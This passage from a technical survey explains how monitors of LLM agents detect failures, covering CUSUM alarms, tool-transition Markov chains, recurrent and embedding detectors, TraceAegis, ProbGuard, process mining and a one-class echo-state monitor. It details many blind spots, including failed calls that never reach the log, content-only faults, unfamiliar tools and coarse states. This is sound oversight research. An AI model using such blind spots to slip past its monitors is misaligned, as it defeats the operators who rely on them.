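Version 1 also reported a correlation of 0.530 between the intervals at which the emotion model and the simple error monitor changed from alarm to silence. Version 2 still reports this correlation but withdraws the earlier interpretation of it, because both monitors respond to the error rate and controlling for that rate reduces the correlation to −0.007. The finding that both monitors have the same two regimes doesn't depend on this correlation.

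### Predicting the critical interval

One can estimate where the change from alarm to silence should occur. At the threshold $\theta = 0.7$ the score is 0.6 above its resting level $B = 0.10$. During a gap of $\Delta t$ seconds it loses a share $1 - 2^{-\Delta t/T}$ of that excess, where $T$ is the half-life. The score can stay up only if the average step adds at least as much as the gap removes. If $r$ is the average amount added per step, the two balance at

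$$\Delta t^{*} = -\frac{T}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{r}{\theta - B}\right).$$

With $r = 0.025$ and $T = 150$ seconds, the critical interval is 9.2 seconds.

For Modgil's 20 runs, the formula predicted critical intervals between 5.6 and 13.4 seconds. Replays placed the actual interval somewhere between 1 and 5 seconds in three runs, between 5 and 15 in eight, and between 15 and 30 in nine, so only eight predictions were consistent with the replays. A guess of 10 seconds for every run would have matched the same eight, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude but doesn't distinguish between runs.

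Modgil attributes the misses to bursts of setbacks, which an average can't represent. Suppose setbacks add a total of 1.0 to the score over 40 steps at 15-second intervals, so that $r$ is again 0.025. The score levels off below 0.5 if the setbacks are spread evenly, but if they all fall in the last ten steps, at 0.1 each, it passes 0.7 on the eighth of those steps and stays above 0.7 until the end. Estimating $r$ only from the steps before the score peaked was meant to improve the formula, but it reduced the matches from 8 to 6.

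Step counts don't suit every purpose either. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that a rule limiting the age of information in physical time needs timestamps. The number of steps also depends on the software. In *ShellBench*, models made 59% more tool calls in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than their own average across programs. A delay counted in steps also has no fixed duration. Twenty-two steps take 34 seconds at Modgil's measured pace and 22 minutes at one step a minute. Dubey left latency out of the released version of his monitor because it depends on the machine. Operators who use time should at least log the intervals between steps, since otherwise they can't know which row of the table applies to them.

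### Alarms on a level and alarms on a crossing

The monitor raised 47 alarms in the worst run because it used a level trigger, which raises an alarm on every step where the score is high. The count therefore doesn't mean that 47 things went wrong. An edge trigger raises an alarm only when the score rises through the threshold, and can't raise another until the score has fallen below a second, lower value. The lower value prevents small movements from causing repeated alarms when the score hovers around 0.7.

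Modgil tested an edge trigger with the same threshold of 0.7, a re-arming level of 0.5 and a minimum wait of five steps between alarms. At intervals of 0 and 1 second, the edge trigger fired exactly once in every run, while the level trigger fired a median of 18 times. At 5 and 15 seconds, the edge trigger fired at most twice. In a live run of 32 steps, it fired once, when the score rose from 0.603 to 0.750, while the level trigger was on for 25 steps.

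Real intervals are uneven, so Modgil also replayed the 20 runs with the five measured sequences of intervals. The score crossed the threshold only once in 19 of them. When Modgil stretched the same sequences to bring each run near its critical interval, the score crossed more than once in 9 of the 20 runs, and up to four times. The edge trigger still never fired more than three times.

An edge trigger does not fix the clock problem. From 150 seconds the score never reached 0.7, so neither trigger fired. An edge trigger can also miss a second fault that begins while the score is still high from the first. *CUSP* (2026), a hazard monitor for off-road vehicles, instead resets its CUSUM to zero after each alarm and starts again. In the tool-error example, this would remind the operator by repeating the alarm about every 13 steps for as long as 40% of the calls kept failing.

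Reducing the number of alarms does not necessarily improve their timing. On the one run with human labels, the edge trigger matched none of the steps where at least two of three annotators would have intervened. However, the annotators barely agreed with one another.

### Runs that end too soon

At a threshold of 6.9, the tool-error detector needed about 22 steps to detect a rise in failures to 40%. In the largest outside benchmark that Dubey used, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the onset, and only 6.9% had nine steps or more.

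We assume that CUSUM's sum is zero when the fault begins. With three calls left, the sum cannot reach a threshold of 6.9, and it reaches a threshold of 4 only if all three calls fail, which has a probability of 6%. With nine calls left, the probability of an alarm is about 11% at a threshold of 6.9 and 45% at a threshold of 4.

Short runs also leave less time for false alarms, which partly makes up for this. At a threshold of 4, about 1% of healthy ten-step runs would set off an alarm, so an operator who restarts the detector with every run can use a low threshold. Getting more evidence from each step would also save time. An error flag provides very little evidence, and a score that also reflects the content of the results could separate healthy from faulty steps faster.

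### Steps that depend on one another

CUSUM treats each step as independent evidence, but agents often retry failed calls. Suppose that 10% of a healthy agent's calls still fail, but that a call fails half the time if the previous one failed. Three failures in a row, enough to reach a threshold of 4, then occur after 78 steps on average. With independent calls, the mean time to false alarm at this threshold was about 450 steps. The overall error rate is 10% in both cases, so an operator who checked only that rate would not notice the difference.

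Dependence between observations also slows detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to the tokens of an answer to find where the model begins to make things up. The paper derives a theoretical minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, which it describes as optimistic because neighbouring tokens are correlated and each adds less information than an independent one would.

The problem predates language models, and *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites work from the early 1990s on control charts for correlated data. A sensible first step is to measure the correlation between successive scores. *Parity-Skeleton First-Passage Dynamics and Optimal Intervention in Two-Sided Discrete Monitoring Systems* (2026) recommends its own model, which assumes independence, only when this correlation is below 0.5,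 and suggests models that track a hidden state when it is higher. That limit comes from simulations of a different kind of monitor, and the retry example above shows that a correlation just under 0.5 can seriously degrade CUSUM's performance. Some parts of an agent's log may have almost no correlation. In Modgil's small sample of timings, the correlation between successive intervals was 0.03.

A common remedy is to monitor prediction errors instead of the raw data. One trains a model on healthy runs to predict the next observation from the earlier ones. If the model has learned the regular patterns, what remains is mostly noise, which is closer to independent. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, build a CUSUM on this idea. From each error $e_t$ they compute

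$$\phi_t = (e_t - \mu)^2 - \sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the errors on healthy data. On such data $\phi_t$ averages zero. It becomes positive when the errors grow or vary more, and the CUSUM adds up $\phi_t - c$, with $c$ set to half the smallest change worth detecting. The method needs no examples of failure.

Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos prove a lower bound on the mean time to false alarm, mainly for when the errors are independent. The threshold this guarantee requires is of little use for short agent runs. For 1,000 steps between false alarms, the sum needs at least 56 steps to reach the threshold, even with the most favourable $c$ and the largest possible error at every step. An operator would have to use healthy runs to set a lower threshold, and would lose the guarantee.

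The method can also miss a change that makes the data easier to predict. An agent stuck in a loop could cause such a change, because after a few identical calls the next one is easy to predict. The paper tested the method on target tracking, chaotic systems and network security, but not on language-model agents. Dubey's monitor applies the same principle to agents and adds up its prediction errors with a CUSUM. Dubey reports that it missed slow goal drift because each step remained predictable from the one before.

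### Changes that are not faults

A coding agent typically reads files, then edits them, then runs tests. The distribution of its tool calls changes at each transition, and a detector that reports these changes is statistically correct but useless to the operator.

Agents differ in how sharp these transitions are. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) compared three coding agents that had to solve visual puzzles by writing a program. The median number of tool calls before the first write was 3 for OpenAI's Codex, 7 for Claude Code and 19 for Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code inspected the image, wrote the program and then checked the output in three distinct phases, and 56% of its calls in the last phase were to view images. Gemini CLI kept measuring pixels throughout the session while it revised its program. Codex usually wrote its program in nearly a single pass, so a detector fitted on Codex might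 well flag a late burst of image views that would be normal for Claude Code.

The error rate also varies by phase. Suppose 25% of calls fail while the agent is testing, because unfinished code fails its tests. The sum in the detector built for a rise from 10% to 40% would then drift up by an average of 0.04 per step, even though nothing is wrong. If the operator gives the testing phase its own baseline of 25% and looks for a rise to 55%, each error adds 0.79 and each success subtracts 0.51. The sum then drifts down by an average of 0.19 per step during healthy testing.

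*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, generalizes this principle. It scores each action by its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the monitor assigned to it given the history and context. In its worked example, a system that answers medication questions has a 96% chance of responding cautiously, but gives a confident answer without a source. The surprise is $-\log 0.04 = 3.2$, above the alarm threshold of 2.5. In another context, the same answer could be likely and score low. Xie's suggestion of testing for a change in the distribution given the past applies the same principle.

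The monitor still has to identify which phase the agent is in. Tool names are often enough for a rough guess. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) instead learns a state machine from past runs and follows each new run through it, which takes 0.006 milliseconds per run. But its alarm rules, which look for repeated cycles and for runs that visit few states, barely separated successful runs from failed ones. On one of four datasets, the rules caught every failure, but only 16% of flagged runs had failed, no better than flagging runs at random. The paper attributes this to states that were too coarse on that dataset and one other.

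Conditioning on the phase creates two problems. The monitor needs enough healthy steps from each phase to estimate a separate baseline for it. And if the monitor infers the phase from the agent's behaviour, a confused agent that goes back to reading files for no reason may look like a healthy one that has begun a new phase.

### Failures that never reach the log

All these methods depend on the log containing the events they count. In Claude Code, users can send data to a monitor through hooks, small programs that run at set points in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, the PostToolUse event occurs only when a tool call succeeds, and a failed call triggers a different event, PostToolUseFailure. The logging hook that Modgil first released with the paper used only PostToolUse, so it would never have recorded a failed command. The study's timings came from a different logger that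 also recorded failures, so its results are unaffected.

With such a hook, the tool-error CUSUM would stay at zero no matter how many calls failed. In the customer support run, the log would omit the three refund timeouts and go straight from the note to the store credit. The only trace of the timeouts would be a gap of at least 19 seconds between those two records.

A hook registered for both events still misses some calls. Claude Code rejects a call before it runs if the tool doesn't exist, the arguments are invalid, or the user or a rule denies permission, and neither event occurs. A denied call does trigger PreToolUse, the event before execution, so a monitor can find it by looking for PreToolUse events with no matching outcome. A call with invalid arguments doesn't trigger PreToolUse, so a monitor would have to look in the conversation for the error message the model receives. An agent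 that has lost track of its tools may produce many of these errors.

Records can also be in the wrong order. When Claude Code makes several calls in parallel, their hooks run at the same time, so the order in the log may reflect which call finished first. The same hooks also run for calls by subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task. Unless the monitor separates records by the agent identifier in each one, it will treat two interleaved streams as one and may report changes that neither agent made. Before relying on a detector, an operator can make a tool fail on purpose, request a tool that doesn't exist and deny a permission, then check whether all three appear in the log.

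## How do sequence models recognise an unusual series of actions?

The simplest sequence model is a table of how often each tool follows another. An operator counts consecutive pairs of tools in healthy runs, turns the counts into probabilities, and scores a new run by adding up how improbable each of its transitions is. Statisticians call this a first-order Markov chain, because the prediction for the next tool depends only on the current one.

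### Counting pairs of tools

Suppose that the online shop has kept 100 healthy runs of its support agent, with 572 transitions between eight tools. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times that tool $j$ came directly after tool $i$, and $c_i$ the number of times that any tool came after $i$. The estimated probability of the transition is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + \alpha}{c_i + \alpha m},$$

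where $m = 8$ is the number of tools and $\alpha$ is a small constant, here 1. The surprise of a transition is $-\log \hat P(j \mid i)$, and the score of a run is the sum of its surprises. For the run that ended in the $380.00 credit, invented but plausible counts give the following.

| Steps | Transition | $c_{ij}$ of $c_i$ | $\hat P$ | Surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | read_ticket → get_order | 92 of 100 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
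| 2–3 | get_order → search_policy | 90 of 112 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 3–4 | search_policy → get_photo | 60 of 92 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 | get_photo → add_note | 59 of 72 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| 5–6 | add_note → issue_refund | 69 of 92 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 6–7 | issue_refund → issue_refund | 6 of 92 | 0.07 | 2.66 | 4.22 |
| 7–8 | issue_refund → issue_refund | 6 of 92 | 0.07 | 2.66 | 6.88 |
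| 8–9 | issue_refund → issue_credit | 0 of 92 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 11.49 |
| 9–10 | issue_credit → close_ticket | 11 of 12 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 12.00 |

If the first refund had gone through and the agent had closed the ticket, the total would have been 1.85. The score needs only the name of the next tool, so a monitor that holds each call before it executes would detect the jump from 6.88 to 11.49 before the shop books the credit.

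The constant $\alpha$ handles pairs that never occurred in the healthy runs. Without it, the step from issue_refund to issue_credit would have zero probability and infinite surprise, so a single new pair would be enough to flag any run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent traces to estimate their reliability, also adds one to every count for this reason. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the surprise of the unseen pair from 4.6 to 6.8. Smoothing also gives unseen pairs a lower surprise when the first tool is rarely used. The healthy agent used issue_credit only 12 times, so any unseen successor of it gets a surprise of 3.0, compared with 4.6 for an unseen successor of issue_refund.

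Longer runs get higher totals even if nothing is wrong. The ordinary refund run averages 0.31 per transition, so a healthy run of 40 steps at that average would also reach 12. Dividing by the number of transitions removes this effect but hides single anomalies. In a run of 100 steps, one transition with a surprise of 4.6 raises the average by only 0.04. A CUSUM avoids both problems. If it subtracts an allowance of 1.0 from each surprise and never falls below zero, it stays at zero throughout the long healthy run but climbs from zero at step 6 to 6.9 at step 9 in the support run. Other predictors can replace the table, including reservoir networks, whose recurrent connections stay random and untrained.

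In a table of pairs, the probability of the next tool depends only on the current one. In healthy runs, the agent calls get_order after a refund that timed out and then tries the refund again. If it did the same after a successful refund, it would pay the customer twice, and the score would not change. One remedy is to include the result in the symbol, so that "issue_refund, timeout" and "issue_refund, done" count as different events. Another is to predict from the last two tools, but this raises the number of free probabilities from 56 to 448. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses between one-tool and two-tool memory using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. For the shop, the log-likelihood would have to rise by more than 392, so the longer memory would have to double the probability of a typical transition. Most of the probabilities in the table are already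 above one half, so 100 runs can't justify the larger model. A hidden Markov model keeps a longer memory by inferring an unobserved stage from the calls. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), the detector ChainWatch applies one to tool calls, with six stages that correspond to the phases of an attack.

### From system calls to recurrent networks

The idea comes from computer security, where Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed in 1996 to recognise intrusions on Unix computers from short windows of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A window that never occurs in normal operation counts as a mismatch. The support run contains eight three-step windows, and at least the two that include the step from refund to credit would be new. *Whetstones* (2026) traces the development of host monitoring from the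 system-call windows of Hofmeyr and colleagues to the present, and describes it as progress in what monitors can observe rather than in detection methods.

Instead of storing windows, DeepLog (2017) predicts the next log message. It trains a recurrent neural network on logs from normal operation, as *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) explains. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. It ranks the possible next messages by probability, and DeepLog raises an alarm if the actual message is not among the probable ones. In the shop example, the ranking after issue_refund would be close_ticket, get_order, issue_refund. A monitor that accepts the top three would let the retries pass and stop the credit, while one that accepts only the top two would flag the first retry. A person has to choose this cutoff, both in DeepLog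 and in the related methods that the paper reviews.

A recurrent network can use the whole history without a separate count for every combination, but *AnomalyGen* (2026) notes that models of this type flag valid paths as anomalous when training data are sparse. The problem is worse for agents because they vary so much and operators keep giving them new tools. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors including a recurrent network that reads tool names. The network represents every unfamiliar tool by one special symbol that never occurs in training, so its response to that symbol is arbitrary. The ranking of the detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test came from known tools. Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names in training with the special symbol removed the reversal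 for the recurrent network. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, but a model trained only on healthy runs would have the same problem with unfamiliar tools.

Even when the tools are known, their names can be the wrong thing to model. In the support run, for example, a model given only tool names can't distinguish a credit of $38.00 from one of $380.00. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on attacks that changed the arguments or results of tool calls. Given tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.64 on new tasks. With the text of the arguments and results, this rose above 0.89.

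### Trajectory Guard: comparing a plan with its task

An embedding makes text usable for such a model by representing it as a list of numbers, which a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tests three ways of detecting anomalies in embedded steps. The training data were 5,752 healthy runs from two public datasets, with steps recorded as short commands in one and as structured tool calls in the other. To create anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that didn't belong. In one example, a telecom agent that had to upgrade a phone and transfer a landline also searched for new apps to download.

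The first attempt averaged the embeddings of all steps in a run and passed the result to standard outlier detectors. Averaging discards the order of the steps. It also dilutes anomalies, because one odd step among ten moves the average by only a tenth of the difference between that step and a normal one. Three detectors reached F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69, where F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). The test had 836 anomalous runs and 1,000 healthy ones, so flagging every run would have scored 0.63, higher than two of the three detectors.

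Advani then trained the embedding model to place each task close to its own run and far from other runs. This raised F1 to about 0.82, because many of the inserted steps were reasonable on their own but irrelevant to the task. The model still ignored the order of steps, and what it learned from one dataset's format interfered with its performance on the other.

The final design adds a recurrent autoencoder. It reads the embedded steps in order and compresses them into a vector of 128 numbers, $v_s$, from which a second network tries to rebuild the whole sequence. Reconstruction works well for sequences like those in training and less well for unfamiliar ones. A separate network turns the task into another vector of the same length, $v_t$. With Euclidean distance, training minimises

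$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lVert v_t - v_s\rVert - \lVert v_t - v_s'\rVert + 1\bigr) + 0.5\, L_{\text{rec}},$$

where $v_s'$ comes from a run for a different task and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the mean squared reconstruction error. The first term disappears once the task is closer to its own run than to the other one by a margin of at least 1. On validation data, this term alone gave an F1 of 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92.

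The combined model also scored 0.92 on the test set. The reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of the healthy runs in the tool-call dataset and 9% in the other. It took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, compared with 557 to 735 for the language models that Advani called through an API. One of these, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95.

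These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. As Advani acknowledges, GPT-5 made the test anomalies by the same procedure as the anomalies used to set the threshold. The model caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but neither contained healthy runs, so a detector that flagged every run would have caught 100%. The fixed size of $v_s$ also limits how much information it can hold, and F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

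This system is a trained neural network with no hand-written rules, although Zavrak lists it as rule-based in a comparison of detectors. It scores a complete plan rather than each step as it happens. One could run it on every partial sequence, but it learned from whole plans and might treat an unfinished one as malformed. It treats a plan as normal if it resembles the training plans and suits the task. The steps contain actions without their results, so it can't represent an anomaly that depends on a result. In the support run, its input would include the three refund calls but not the timeouts.

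### TraceAegis: learning the permitted order and its conditions

*TraceAegis* derives readable rules from the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls in healthy runs. People can use these rules to see why a run looks wrong, which they can't tell from a single score. One of its test agents, which directs patients to hospital departments, looks up valid symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments and then fetches a checklist from each.

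The method first assigns every tool to a level. Each tool's starting level is its earliest position in any healthy run, and the method then lowers levels until no healthy run goes from a higher level to a lower one. The keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the 18 departments on level 3. Tools on the same level may occur in any order. For example, a patient with ankle pain and anxiety can go to orthopaedics or psychiatry first. The method then splits a run that includes both departments into two units, one per department, each with one tool from every level.

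Next, a language model reads each unit and writes down its conditions and outcome, for example that knee pain led to orthopaedics. It merges the rules for units with the same tools, so that the rule for orthopaedics covers both knee pain and arm pain. To check a new run, the system looks for units that have never occurred before. If it finds none, a language model compares the run's conditions with the learned rules. One similar item per condition is enough for a match.

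The benchmark contains 1,300 healthy and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs have a new and malicious sequence of calls. The others have a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain being sent to psychiatry. The table shows how many of the 150 runs of each type the system caught with different language models.

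| Language model | Clinic, new sequence | Clinic, wrong content | Purchasing, new sequence | Purchasing, wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 143 | 137 | 150 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 140 | 142 | 150 | 109 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 142 | 149 | 150 | 130 |
| Qwen3 235B | 142 | 148 | 150 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 141 | 148 | 150 | 130 |

The content check and the false alarm rate depend on the language model, but the order check hardly does. The test used equal numbers of healthy and abnormal runs, and the reported precision and recall imply that the clinic version flagged about 3% of healthy runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma. The same models did worse when asked directly whether a run was abnormal. On the clinic runs, DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 of 0.85 this way and 0.97 with the learned rules. When the runs were not split into units, the score with the learned rules fell to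 0.76, because the rules mixed the symptoms of several departments.

In a test at a technology company, the system caught 132 of 140 attacks on the path of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. One attack moved the verification step to after the final report. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test. All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, which makes the order of steps easy to learn.

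A looser workflow would be a problem, because one unusual healthy run can merge the levels. Suppose the shop's agent once closed a spam ticket straight after reading it. This moves the tool close_ticket to level 2. Since close_ticket normally comes last and levels can't decrease along a run, the algorithm also moves every tool between read_ticket and close_ticket to level 2. It then accepts refunds, credits and order checks in any sequence, so the support run passes the sequence check. Only the language model's comparison of conditions could still catch it. The published tests also apply the rules to finished runs, so they don't show how early in a run an alarm would come.

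### ProbGuard: estimating the chance of an unsafe outcome

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain to predict danger rather than to measure how unusual a run is, because an unusual run may be harmless and a common one dangerous. An expert first defines the unsafe state, for instance that a household robot has been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The system describes each moment by yes-or-no facts taken from this definition: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the ten-minute limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state of the chain.

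The system then counts transitions between states in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and it turned the stove on next in 31 of them (16.85%). Smoothing again gives a small probability to unseen transitions, but only to those the expert considers possible.

From the finished chain one can calculate the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a robot in the kitchen with the stove on leaves with a probability of 30% and otherwise switches the stove off and finishes. Once outside, it returns in time with a probability of 80% and otherwise stays away too long. If $u_{\text{in}}$ and $u_{\text{out}}$ are the probabilities of an unsafe end from these two states, then

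$$u_{\text{in}} = 0.3\,u_{\text{out}}, \qquad u_{\text{out}} = 0.2 + 0.8\,u_{\text{in}},$$

which gives $u_{\text{in}} = 0.08$ and $u_{\text{out}} = 0.26$. The chance of staying safe is 92% in the kitchen and 74% outside. A monitor with a threshold of 90% would intervene as soon as the robot left, before it had broken the rule.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs. The monitor checks the state at every step. When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below the threshold, the "stop" mode ends the run, while the "re-prompt" mode warns the agent and lets it continue.

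| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes but also lost 82% of the completed tasks. A threshold of 0.3 prevented 28% and lost 18%. The estimates therefore separated safe runs from unsafe ones only moderately. A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a warning rather than a halt, and re-prompting prevented 65% of the unsafe outcomes while losing 20% of the completed tasks.

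The monitor was also tested on a simulated self-driving car, which does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. The paper's longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

Thirty runs is a small sample for such estimates. According to the paper's analysis, estimating the relevant probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving scenarios.

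This monitor doesn't model which sequences are normal. It ignores a bizarre run that stays away from the unsafe state, and it can flag a path that most runs take. It also can't represent a danger that the expert didn't define, or any history that the chosen facts leave out. For the support agent, someone would have to define paying twice as unsafe and add a fact for "the last refund timed out and nobody has checked the order since". An operator who has thought of that fact could forbid payments while it is true. The chain is more useful when a state is only sometimes dangerous, so a ban would block too much legitimate work.

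### Process maps that people can read

Process mining, originally developed for business workflows, offers an alternative that a person can inspect. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) gives the standard definitions. An event has a case identifier, an activity and a timestamp, and a trace is the series of events in one case. Process discovery builds a model of the workflow from many traces, and conformance checking compares traces with such a model. For an agent, a case is a run and an activity is usually a tool call.

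Conversations need an extra labelling step, because two messages with different wording may do the same thing. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to read all sessions, write a shared list of activities such as "request confirmation", and label every turn with one of them. If a label is so broad that it covers both a healthy and a faulty message, the resulting map loses the difference between them.

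Fournier and colleagues drew two maps from their 290 runs of a calculator application. One shows how often each call follows another, which made the rare and needless parenthesis call easy to find. The other shows which calls depend on earlier ones and where the path branches. After a division, for example, either the calculator agent or the manager agent performed the addition. A language model then searched the developers' instructions for an explanation of this branch. It found the prescribed order of operations but nothing that would let the manager do the addition.

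A fitted detector would classify the manager's frequent calls as normal, but a developer who read the map could see that they were wrong and try to correct them. The manager still made some calls after the team gave it an empty list of tools. The calls stopped only after the team also rewrote the task description and the manager's instructions to forbid them.

Maps of this kind need many runs, because only some of the runs reach each branch. For one formula in a toy application, only 122 of the 290 runs passed through the branch after division. Seeing an alternative that 1% of runs take there, with 95% confidence, would require more than 298 runs through that branch, or about 708 runs in total.

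The study did not use its maps to detect failures, so it reports no detection or false-alarm rates. Conformance checking could turn a map into a monitor that replays each run and reports the first step the map does not allow. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts this kind of check to tool-using agents and can run it during execution or on recorded runs. Its constraints come from a written specification, so it does not learn faulty patterns from past runs, but someone must know the correct procedure in advance. *TrajAD*, which also locates the faulty step, is trained on labelled failures, and detectors of this type need examples of what can go wrong instead of a specification.

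## How well does a monitor trained only on healthy runs work?

A one-class monitor learns what healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when a new run departs from them, so it needs no examples of failure or written specification. The most detailed test of such a monitor on agents is in Dubey's August 2026 preprint, which also reports negative results thoroughly.

Dubey collected 2,823 runs with three agent frameworks. Qwen2.5 (7B and 3B) and Llama 3.1 8B ran locally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was called through an API. The agents used mock tools or worked through research tasks. Dubey injected most of the failures so that their onset would be known, for example by making the agent loop, letting tool errors pile up, changing the agent's goal or corrupting the content it received.

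### From steps to an alarm

Dubey's monitor predicts each step with an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. If $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describes step $t$, the standard form of such a network is

$$m_t = \tanh(A x_t + B m_{t-1}), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = C m_t.$$

The vector $m_t$ is the network's memory of the run so far, and $A$ and $B$ are the random matrices. Training fits only $C$, the linear readout, to predict the next step in healthy runs. The random connections mix the present step with earlier ones in many ways, and the regression picks out the mixtures that help. Fitting only the readout takes far less data and computing time than training a whole network. Dubey uses an ensemble of such networks, so the result depends less on any one random draw.

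The monitor uses prediction error to measure how unexpected its input is. It computes the error separately for each channel, a group of features such as the text or the token probabilities. Each channel's error goes into its own cumulative sum (CUSUM), with an allowance $k$ for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these sums exceeds a threshold $h$.

A fault that affects only one channel can still trigger the alarm, because the alarm depends on the largest sum. In the customer support run, the first refund timeout would raise the sum for latency and errors while the text looked normal. The second and third timeouts might add less, since healthy runs also contain a few retries.

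The threshold $h$ also comes from healthy runs. One records the highest value that any of the sums reaches in each run and sets $h$ so that only 5% of the runs exceed it. Dubey requires at least 15 healthy runs for a baseline. With 15 runs, each is 6.7% of the set, so the 5% target is only approximate.

### Simulated and real results

The abstract reports that the monitor detects 71% of failures at a false-alarm budget of 5%, with an AUROC of 0.872. According to the body of the paper, these figures are averages over five repetitions of a simulation, with an actual false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The abstract gives them directly after the size of the corpus, which makes them look like results on the 2,823 runs. The simulator contained no language model; it generated the step features directly and gave each type of failure a built-in signature. The 71% therefore shows only that the monitor can recover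 patterns that its developer put into the simulated data, and Dubey states that no claim about deployment rests on this part of the study.

On real runs, the monitor's detection rate depended on the type of failure. It caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, between 66% and 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of the five real datasets, and between 0% and 20% of wrong documents. The network learned from healthy runs, in which the agent moves on to a new step, so it presumably predicted a different step when the agent repeated a call. A wrong document leaves the tool, the latency and the error flag unchanged, and its text differs from the previous document's about as much as any new document's would.

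Pooled over ten datasets, the monitor caught 74% of the failures that changed the agent's behaviour and 27% of those that changed only the content. Dubey then added nine features about the content, one of which flags retrieved text that shares too little vocabulary with the task. Used as a separate alarm, these features raised detection of content failures to 58%. When the old and new features shared one limit on false alarms, detection of content failures rose to only 45%, and detection of behavioural failures fell from 74% to 73%. The 45% is the fairer figure, because a separate alarm adds its own false alarms.

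The monitor missed corruption in tool results that the telemetry left out, because its content features had nothing to analyse. It also couldn't recognise garbling in very short results because they contained too little text.

### The effect of the horizon

Dubey compared the network with a simpler detector that has no memory and uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a step lies from the average healthy step, accounting for which features usually vary together. The network's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher among failures with at most three steps left after the onset, and 40 points higher among failures with nine or more steps left.

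This fits how the two methods work. A CUSUM over two or three steps contains little more than the single most surprising step, which the distance measure also captures. Over nine steps, it can add up small deviations that are each unremarkable. The size of the 40-point lead is less certain than its direction, because it may rest partly on simulated runs. Dubey used the simulator partly because it could supply horizons of any length, which the real datasets could not.

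The detectors also caught different failures. In a pool of 1,002 runs with injected failures, which appears to include simulated runs, both caught 372, the network alone caught 273, the distance measure alone caught 57, and neither caught 300. Since only one detector caught a third of the failures, Dubey combined their scores with a logistic regression, which needs labelled failures. The combination had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.826) than the network (0.802) or the distance measure (0.807). But on each of the eight datasets, the better single detector caught at least as many failures as the combination, and its detection rate was 14 points higher on average. The combination is therefore mainly useful to an operator who doesn't know how long runs continue after something goes wrong. The regression gave the distance measure 99% of the weight where horizons were short and 38% where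 they were long.

### A new model needs a new baseline

A monitor fitted on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of only 0.527 on Llama 3.1 8B, although both models followed the same task plan. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The Llama failures were therefore detectable, and the problem was the Qwen baseline, against which a healthy Llama run can look as unusual as a failed one.

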